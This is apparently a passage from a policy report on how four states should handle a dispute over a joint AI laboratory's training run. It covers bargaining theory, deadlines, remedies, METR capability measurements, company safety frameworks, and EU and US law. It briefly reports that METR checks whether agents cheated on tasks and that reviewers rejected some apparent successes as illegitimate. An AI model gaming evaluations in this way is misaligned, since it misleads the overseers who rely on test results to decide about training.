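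In Rubinstein's model, nobody receives anything before an agreement. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* extends it to talks in which the parties also receive payoffs while they disagree, which is much closer to a dispute over a live training run. In this version, even fully informed and rational players may delay agreement. How long they delay depends on those payoffs, not on how patient they are, and with some payoffs they always agree at once. This is encouraging for drafters, who can change what a government earns during a dispute but not how patient it is.

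Side payments can also end a dispute in which one party profits from delay. If the added risk from continued training harms the other three states by 1.5 a day, they could offer D a payment of 1 a day to stop, which is more than the 0.8 it nets from continuing. The run would stop early, but the payment would reward D for a bad objection, and D might well make another.

A default also determines what each party can threaten. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who make voters a take-it-or-leave-it budget proposal. If the voters refuse, the law imposes a fallback budget. Suppose the decisive voter wants to spend 10 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. With a fallback of 0, this voter will accept anything up to 20. With a fallback of 6, the limit drops to 14. At a fallback of 10 or more, the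 officials can't win any increase.

The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can get. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department can win approval for a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in bad condition. They also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, a reform meant to control spending by making agencies justify their budgets from nothing, could strengthen agencies whose services voters would hate to lose.

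Oregon later provided a real test. Without voter approval, its school districts could levy only an amount based on their 1916 spending and growing by 6% a year, which for many districts was zero or close to it. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" raised this fallback to at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

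In the joint laboratory, an interim halt is a terrible fallback for D. If B drafts the terms for resuming, it could demand concessions unrelated to cyberattacks, such as access to the laboratory's training data. If training continues by default, D could offer a token audit to partners who fear something worse. A partial freeze gives both sides a more tolerable fallback. This limits what either can demand, which is an advantage even when both sides are content to wait.

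This protection depends on who may make proposals, and how often. Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled one person making a series of proposals, each adapted to the policy left by earlier votes. In their model, that person gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even against sophisticated voters, if the range of possible policies is rich enough. A secretariat with the sole right to propose monthly changes to a freeze might therefore get the freeze it wanted, so the states should let any member propose changes.

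### Deadlines in theory and in the laboratory

Two sides can go on arguing even when both lose from delay. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side loses something every day it stays in the dispute and the first to give up forfeits the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 18 and each side loses 0.2 a day. In the standard solution, each side gives up with a daily probability of 0.2 / 18, or 1 in 90, which is just enough to make the other indifferent between staying and giving up. On average, one side gives up after about 45 days, by which time the two sides together have lost 18, the full value of the prize.

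*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) shows that costly delay can improve the eventual decision by making negotiators more willing to share what they know. If D keeps paying to contest the finding when it gains nothing from the delay, the others have some reason to believe that D sincerely thinks the test was contaminated.

In their model, a deadline can also go wrong in two ways. Negotiators may stall, making no concessions until just before the end, or they may reach a deadlock and never concede again. Extending the deadline hurts the parties if they are stalling but helps them if they are deadlocked. When the initial conflict is of intermediate size, the best deadline is finite but not immediate. Stalling and deadlock probably look much the same to an arbiter on day 80, so a rule that automatically grants more time whenever talks have stopped would be a mistake.

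Experiments support the prediction of a last-minute rush. In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published experiments in which anonymous pairs bargained through computers over how to divide their chances of winning a prize. A pair that did not agree before a fixed deadline got nothing. Agreements bunched just before the deadline. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, describe this bunching as far more robust to changes in the bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

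Gneezy and colleagues then tested whether a deadline also changes who wins. In each game, a proposer offered a responder part of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. The responder could refuse and wait for a higher offer, and the proposer could raise the offer or end the game, leaving both with nothing. If players care only about money, the responder should get 24 tokens when there is no deadline, because the proposer always does better by adding a token than by walking away. With a deadline, the proposer should get 24 tokens, because he or she can wait until the last second and offer only one.

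The 96 participants, mostly students in Boston, played 25 games each.

| Condition | Average accepted offer, in tokens | Share of games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 13.34 | 87% |
| Three minutes | 11.48 | 80% |
| One minute | 10.52 | 78% |

The deadline moved the split in the direction the theory predicted, but by much less, presumably because people refuse offers they find insulting. It also led to more games with no agreement. In a threshold dispute, a deadline likewise favours whoever can make the last move. If D may file new evidence on day 89 and nobody may answer it, D has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its evidence.

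Later experiments suggest ways to reduce the rush. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2005), in *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, found that people agreed earlier when the amount to be divided shrank over time, and when they alternated roles across repeated games. The equivalent of a shrinking amount is for both sides to lose something each day the dispute continues. States in a long-lived joint laboratory would alternate roles naturally if each expected to defend some findings and contest others.

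A very short deadline can do more harm than good. When pairs of students in Turkey divided a salary budget, 4.5% of the pairs failed to agree within ten minutes, but 31.4% failed when they had 90 seconds and 38.1% when they had 45. Even with the shorter deadlines, they had time to exchange several offers. Disagreement was more common when their opening proposals were far apart, as they could easily be, because one student could appeal to an earlier two-to-one split and the other to equality. States that disagree about what "hardened" means may be in a similar position. Other experiments have found that people concede more readily under time pressure, so the evidence doesn't point to one ideal deadline length.

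*Ultimatum Deadlines* reports an experiment in which people making offers that expire, such as job offers with a reply date, tended to set deadlines that were too short. Its model implies that someone who is unsure about the other side's situation should usually allow more time, unless the uncertainty is very large. Drafters who don't yet know how long a good test of hacking ability takes are in a similar position and should probably add time to their first estimate.

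None of these experiments had an arbiter. They show how deadlines affect negotiators, but arbiters with a reputation to protect may behave differently, especially if they don't share in the losses. The evidence is therefore better for predicting when the four states would settle than for predicting when a panel would rule.

### Ways around the clock

A party that gains from delay can obey a time limit and still prolong the dispute. Under an interim halt, B could press the testing panel to issue a new finding on day 89, perhaps about a slightly different checkpoint. If that starts a new 90-day clock, B gains another 27. Under a continue default, D could do the same with a new objection. The agreement should therefore set one clock for each model and its descendants, and add later findings to the existing case. It needs an exception for tests that reveal a substantially greater danger, since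 these may justify stricter limits immediately.

Incomplete data cause more trouble if the time limit starts only when the arbiters have everything they need. The laboratory can hand over logs with gaps, wait for a complaint and then supply some of the missing files, while training continues and D nets 0.8 a day. Starting the time limit on the date of the finding is safer. If evidence is still missing when it expires, the arbiters can draw conclusions against whoever was supposed to provide it.

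Requests to stop the clock are harder to handle because many will be reasonable. A new test, for example, may take six weeks to build. The states could give each side a fixed allowance of stopped days, or switch the default against the side that asks for as long as the clock is stopped. Under the second rule, if D wants 20 more days under a continue default, the run pauses for those 20 days. If B wants them under an interim halt, limited training resumes in an isolated system. A party with a good reason will often accept such terms, at least if the arbiters can refuse to let training resume when even limited training looks too dangerous.

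Evidence from online auctions suggests that a fixed deadline may encourage late filings. People bid at the last moment much more often on eBay, where auctions had a fixed end, than on Amazon, where an auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The arbiters could give the other side five days to answer any evidence that arrives in the final week. They should allow only one such extension, because otherwise a party that wants delay could keep filing evidence to prolong the dispute.

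### Remedies

A bond of fixed size discourages objections but does little about delay. If D must deposit 50 units and will forfeit them if it loses, it may decide not to contest the finding, but once it contests, another day still nets it 0.8. A forfeit that grows each day discourages delay better. If D owes 1 unit for each day of dispute, payable only if it loses, and its chance of losing is *q*, another day of training is worth *q* to it and adds *q* to its expected forfeit. These cancel for every value of *q*, so D is left with only the 0.2 cost of contesting. Under an interim halt, B would similarly owe 0.5 a day if the arbiters cleared the model.

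Setting the forfeit requires knowing what a day of delay is worth to a state, which may value military or diplomatic advantages that it won't disclose. A forfeit that is too small leaves some incentive to delay, and one that is too large deters honest objections, particularly from poorer members. It would also be unfair to charge D for days when the arbiters were slow. The states might do better to charge only for extra time that a party requested or caused, and to collect the forfeit in computing time at the joint laboratory, which all four need.

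Ordinary cost-shifting, in which the loser pays both sides' legal costs, is too weak here. If D lost, its cost of contesting would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 a day, but it would still net 0.6 a day, or 54 over 90 days. Legal fees are small compared with the value of a frontier training run, and this is likely true outside the example too.

Limits on repeat challenges are easy to apply and understand, but they can prevent a party from raising a real problem discovered late, such as a leak of test questions. A neutral timekeeper could allow such a challenge and reject one that merely repeats an earlier challenge. The timekeeper can also decide when a file is complete and whether a request for more time is justified. These powers take away the means of delay, but a party may still have a motive to delay. The timekeeper also needs direct access to the laboratory's records, or it will depend on the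 party whose delays it is meant to prevent. A fixed fee per case would avoid paying the timekeeper more for a longer dispute.

The last remedy comes from contract law. Courts usually fill a gap in a contract with terms that most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes impose a "penalty default", a term the parties would not want, to make them reveal information or write a clearer contract. In one of their examples, an American court will supply a reasonable price if a sales contract omits it, but will generally refuse to enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The buyer and seller can specify a quantity far more easily than a judge can guess it.

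In a threshold dispute, the penalty should fall on whoever has the missing information. If the laboratory doesn't hand over its training logs within ten days, for example, the run could stop and the arbiters could presume that the logs support the finding. If the testing panel refuses to disclose its test methods to the arbiters, they could presume against the finding.

Penalty defaults don't help when nobody has the information. Engineers may be unable to tell whether a test question leaked into trillions of words of training data, and stopping the run won't make them more certain. A harsh default may not produce clearer wording either, because governments sometimes leave a term such as "hardened" vague when they can't agree on it but still want the rest of the treaty. A harsh default also gives the other side the kind of leverage that Oregon's school officials once had over voters. The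 pause for missing logs should end automatically when the laboratory delivers them, so that B can't demand anything else in return for lifting it.

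## Measurements: how far AI advances during a dispute and what can be undone

The losses and daily gains in the worked examples so far are invented. Researchers have measured some of the real quantities, including how fast models improve, how far apart the leading developers are and how much they spend on chips. The figures are rough, but they give some idea of how much can happen during a 90-day dispute.

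### Converting days into capability

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long agents work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

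METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months in its original data for 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate of the recent doubling time was 129 days in October 2026 (95% confidence interval, 104 to 158 days).

If the horizon doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*d*/*T*</sup> during a dispute of *d* days. With a doubling time of 120 days, a round figure inside METR's interval, the factor is about 1.16 for a quick ruling after 25 days, about 1.7 for 90 days and about 8 for a year.

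| Doubling time | 25 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 days | 1.18 | 1.82 | 11.4 |
| 120 days | 1.16 | 1.68 | 8.2 |
| 158 days | 1.12 | 1.48 | 5.0 |
| Seven months | 1.08 | 1.34 | 3.3 |

If the best models can do 12-hour tasks half the time on the day of the finding, they will be able to do 20-hour tasks half the time when the arbiters rule on day 90. The disputed checkpoint is still a fair guide to the current model after 25 days, but on every row of the table it no longer is after a year.

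METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, because its staff have to repair broken tasks and check whether the agent cheated. A 25-day limit therefore leaves time for one careful retest, or perhaps two.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The doubling time describes the best public models from all developers, and a single RL run could gain much more or much less in 90 days. The arbiters would learn more from the run's own scores, if the laboratory shares them. If the four states halt their run, the horizon of the best models elsewhere still grows by a factor of about 1.7 over the 90 days.

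Some errors in measured time horizons have little effect on the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same because the factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

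Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

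Measurements are particularly weak on long tasks. METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

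Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes the relation is fairly regular, so this matters less for the best models, which passed that range long ago.

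The time horizon is probably a better guide in the joint laboratory's dispute than these objections suggest, because a computer can usually check whether a hacking attempt worked. But the time horizon can't show how close the model is to the threshold. A gain of 70% might or might not change whether the model can break into hardened systems.

### Pretraining loss and falling prices

Pretraining loss measures progress before any RL. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in 90 days as it previously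 did in 21 months.

That rate may not last. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) but does not rule it out. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer output. Until someone settles this, the time horizon is the safer basis for estimating how far capability advances in a given number of days.

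The cost of using an existing AI ability can also fall during a dispute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. It has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. If a rival has just released a model with the disputed ability, a task that costs $100 on the day of the finding might cost about $34 at a ruling three months later. More people could then afford to use the ability, whether or not the joint laboratory pauses its own run.

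### Which gains a laboratory can undo

If training continues and the arbiters then uphold the finding, the four states will want to reverse the AI gains made in the meantime. How much they can reverse depends on where those gains have gone.

| Gain | Can the laboratory undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint that never left secure storage | Yes, by locking it away or deleting it | The code, data and experience that produced it |
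| Public access through the laboratory's own servers | Partly, by closing the service | Whatever users generated and saved |
| Another model trained on the checkpoint's outputs | Only if the laboratory controls every copy | Copies in other hands |
| Researchers' knowledge | No | Everything the staff remember, including at their next job |
| Published methods | No | Every reader's copy |
| Stolen or published weights | No | Every copy, and every model that people build from one |

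Developers act as if knowledge were among the hardest gains to take back. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could withdraw a model from sale, but it could not take back a training method that a rival had already learned.

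AI advances that reach the public also spread to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks. Regulators cannot switch off a model that someone runs at home.

### Whether deletion restores the earlier position

If the arbiters uphold the finding, the laboratory deletes the newer checkpoints from the sealed training run and goes back to an old one. This restores the old weights, but the staff still know which data, settings and rewards produced the dangerous ability, and which experiments failed. Their knowledge weakens an argument that a supporter of the continue default could make, that almost nothing in a sealed run is permanent.

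Suppose the disputed ability took 60 days of RL to produce, and the laboratory deletes the result on day 90. If training methods have not improved, repeating the work takes at most another 60 days on the same chips. If the cost of training a model to a given level halves every year, the repeat takes about 51 days. If training costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch found for the price of using models, it takes about 32 days. The last figure is probably too low, because Epoch measured the cost of running models, not training them. In this example, deletion delays the ability by one or two months, but the states still know that the method works, which nobody knew before the run.

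A delay of that length can still be useful. A thief can copy an existing checkpoint, but rebuilding a deleted one takes the method, many chips and several weeks, during which inspectors may notice. Deletion is also far more effective if nobody else has learned the method. The arbiters need the disputed checkpoint for testing, so the states shouldn't delete it before the ruling, but they can lock it away until then.

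All this affects how much harm becomes permanent before the ruling. In the earlier two-period example, halting was better only if at least 47 of the 100 units of harm became permanent in 90 days. A run might well fall below that level if its checkpoints stay sealed, but it could easily exceed it if staff use each new checkpoint to develop the next training method and then discuss the results with colleagues elsewhere.

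### What a halt costs

The cost of idle chips is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. That covers all of the company's computing, including serving customers. If the disputed run used a fifth of such a budget and the chips had no other work, a 90-day halt would waste about $2 billion. Using the chips for other work would reduce this loss, and chips are scarce enough that someone would usually pay to use them.

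Delayed benefits are harder to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a halt postponed such cures by 90 days, some people would die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei still wants slower progress, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on safety.

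When one laboratory stops alone, it loses its lead, but patients lose little because another laboratory will probably offer a similar model within months. If every laboratory stops, none falls behind the others, and the public has to wait out the full delay.

Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026, quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei therefore calls Anthropic's own six-week delay very substantial.

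*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far models whose weights anyone can download trail closed models. For each open-weight model, it found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is larger in cyber capability, the field that matters for this dispute. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured that gap using only tests of cyber capability.

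| Lead over | Size of the lead | Share that a 90-day halt uses up |
|---|---|---|
| The best open-weight model, in general ability | 93 days | 97% |
| The best American open-weight model, in general ability | 177 days | 51% |
| Open-weight models, in cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | 42–49% |
| Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | 25–49% |

The last column assumes that the joint laboratory starts level with the best closed models and makes no progress for 90 days while its rivals keep their pace. The leads also change over time. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because its score stayed the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an average lag of about 4.4 months and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case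 the true leads are longer.

A laboratory that loses its lead may regain it. The case for a halt, as discussed earlier, depends on how quickly a laboratory can catch up, and the recent record is fairly encouraging. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, but the company caught up and then moved ahead. If gw is right that OpenAI lost two years of pretraining, OpenAI also recovered from a setback much longer than 90 days.

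AI-run research could make leads last longer, because the laboratory with the best model would also have the best researcher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. If METR is right, the one-in-ten figure used earlier for the chance of a lasting lead may be too low when a laboratory halts alone.

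### What a partial freeze would have to stop

A freeze on pretraining alone would have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between the two models, which were released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of RL.

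A partial freeze that leaves out RL could push developers towards it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits based on pretraining loss, which does not reflect RL at all. Lorica reports the worry that such limits would lead laboratories to try to get more out of RL, which has safety problems of its own, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. A partial freeze therefore has to cover RL too.

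A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more RL, letting models compute for longer and having them write out their reasoning. These changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. One index, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Better tools and more computing time may therefore account for part of the gain on other measures. Evaluators should have both to find out what the checkpoint can do at its best, but the laboratory's other staff should not be able to use them to upgrade a frozen model.

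Research on algorithms is harder to freeze, since much of it needs only small runs and some needs no runs at all. If gw's account is right, OpenAI's improvements accumulated while its large runs were failing and then took effect within months. The joint laboratory could see a similar jump when training resumes on day 91. The states could cap the computing power for experiments during the freeze. They could also require the run to restart in stages, with a test after each, so that 90 days of new ideas don't all enter the model untested.

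The freeze would also have to stop staff from using the disputed model to do research, because its work could improve the next model even while its own weights stay fixed. It is uncertain how much a cap on computing power would slow such research. Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against such a shortage being a tight limit. But Davidson thinks the shortage may still appear later, and that some better algorithms may emerge only when developers train at a larger scale. If so, stopping large training runs would also slow research.

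To hold the joint laboratory's capability roughly still, then, a partial freeze would have to do more than limit pretraining and RL. It would also have to stop the following:

- training other models on the disputed model's outputs
- upgrades to the model's tools and computing time outside evaluation
- AI research by the disputed model
- use of the run's new methods in sister models

D would lose most of the value of training under such a list, probably more than the 70% assumed in the bargaining example. A shorter list would keep more of that value but also leave more of the danger. A pause on only the large runs would be the easiest to inspect, because those runs use so many chips, but the laboratory could still improve the model in most of the ways that have mattered since 2023.

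## Company frameworks, laws and bills: what they say about the interim period

Models can improve a great deal during a 90-day dispute, but few existing rules deal with disputes directly. Where a rule doesn't cover them, the default depends on who has to prove what. Training continues during the dispute if the developer must stop only after somebody has determined that the model is dangerous, but pauses if the developer may proceed only after showing that the model is safe enough.

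### Company frameworks

Under the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk, scored after safeguards, was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can resume work on a Critical model, the most dangerous kind, once it has specified adequate safeguards, even if the risk score has not fallen. A separate clause in the 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but training could already have resumed by the time a dispute about whether they work begins.

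OpenAI's 2025 framework has no general deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical, and no clause that pauses training in the meantime. Training therefore continues by default, with added precautions. OpenAI promises extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Employees can report suspected violations, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask outside experts for an opinion, but outsiders have no right to contest a decision.

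Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI had stopped to build better safeguards, it might therefore need fewer of them to resume, even while its model's capabilities were still in dispute.

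In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Two weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical while the 2025 framework was still in place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains a much more precise interim rule, though only for security alerts. When the company's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work therefore continues by default during the check, but stops if the time limit expires without an answer. Half an hour is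 far too short to resolve a dispute about capability, but drafters could use the same structure with a longer limit, such as 25 days.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to an interim halt by committing the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment and made delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was well ahead of its competitors. A dispute can therefore be about the company's lead as well as its model. If US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead, and training will usually continue.

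The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on release. Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, its staff must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For some AI research abilities, they must also make one before large-scale internal use. An unresolved dispute therefore delays release, but training can continue.

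### What "cannot rule out" changes

Capability tests can show clearly that a model has a dangerous ability, show clearly that it lacks the ability, or be inconclusive. If restrictions apply only once a model *has reached* a threshold, developers can keep training models with inconclusive results. If restrictions apply whenever testers *cannot rule out* that a model has reached the threshold, developers must restrict those models too. OpenAI used the second kind of wording for Astra in August.

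Suppose testers examine 100 checkpoints, 10 of which have the dangerous ability. They find it in six, clear 70 (one of them wrongly), and can't reach a conclusion on the other 24, three of which have it. A rule that applies only when a model "has reached" the threshold would restrict six checkpoints, while one that also applies when testers "cannot rule out" that it has would restrict 30, including 21 that lack the ability.

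Whether the wider wording is worth it depends on what the restriction is. With the losses from the first worked example in the discussion of decision theory, these are the total losses for the 24 unclear checkpoints:

| Default for the unclear checkpoints | Three with the ability | 21 without it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Partial freeze | 75 | 168 | 243 |
| Interim halt | 0 | 420 | 420 |

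Using "cannot rule out" as the trigger does more harm than good here if it leads to a full halt, but it helps if it leads to a partial freeze. OpenAI's response to Astra was closer to a partial freeze. It applied stricter security to every use of the model, and safety work was to resume first.

The best argument for the wider wording, under which doubt is enough to stop a run, is that it encourages developers to test well. If only a proven crossing stopped the run, a developer would benefit from weak tests. Under the wider wording, it needs strong tests to get the restrictions lifted, and it is usually the party best able to provide them. The wording therefore works like a penalty default in contract law, which gives the better-informed party a reason to disclose what it knows.

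If every test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI assumes, then strictly speaking no test can rule an ability out. A "cannot rule out" rule could therefore make a temporary restriction permanent, so its drafters need to define what counts as ruling an ability out. They could require, for example, that an outside team with the best available tools has tried for three weeks to get the model to show the ability and failed.

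### Law in force

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers contest a model's classification as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk, and can argue in the same notice that the model is exceptional and does not pose such a risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

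These limits on repeat challenges are useful, but the dispute does not affect whether training continues. A developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, all of which it can do while training continues. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to take safety measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last three concern the model's place on the market. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the article sets no time limit for it. A binding decision stays in force while the developer challenges it in the EU's courts, unless a judge suspends it.

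Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Under that wording, a developer that has not finished its risk assessment must stop training. But the developer makes the judgment, so if outside testers disagree, training continues until the Commission steps in.

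California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 does not authorise officials to stop a training run. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not from training them.

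SB 53 sets no rule for the interim period, but it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company has promised to halt at a certain threshold, the state can therefore penalise it for carrying on. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also revise a promise, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. How strictly California interprets these duties will matter elsewhere too, since Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

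The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary review before release, so training continues whatever the reviewers find. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported eight days later that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bills in the US House of Representatives are far more explicit. Representative Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, while Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give them to the Secretary of Commerce.

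| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an order | An incident outside testing, such as a loss of control | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Activities covered | Running the model and access to it; training not named | Development, deployment and internal use |
| During a challenge | The order stays in force | The order stays in force |
| Who can challenge | The company under the order | The developer under the order |
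| Time limit | Five days after the company's petition | 30 days after the developer asks for a hearing |
| If the official misses the limit | The petition fails and the order continues | The provisional order lapses 45 days after service |
| Maximum civil fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

Lieu's bill would do little in a threshold dispute. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from an AI system that they offer to others, and the official can act only after an incident has occurred. The definition of an incident excludes events in structured testing, so if the joint laboratory's panel found in a test that the checkpoint could break into hardened networks, that result alone would not justify an order.

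The bill is more useful on what an order should require. The Secretary must consider graduated responses, including slowing the model down, cutting its computing power, disabling a single ability or going back to an earlier version. A company under an order must also preserve the weights and operating records, so it cannot delete evidence that a later reviewer needs.

The bill's orders have no end date. If the Secretary does not answer the company's petition within five days, the petition counts as refused, and the company has to go to a federal appeals court. This rule is convenient in an emergency, but it gives the government no reason to reexamine a weak order.

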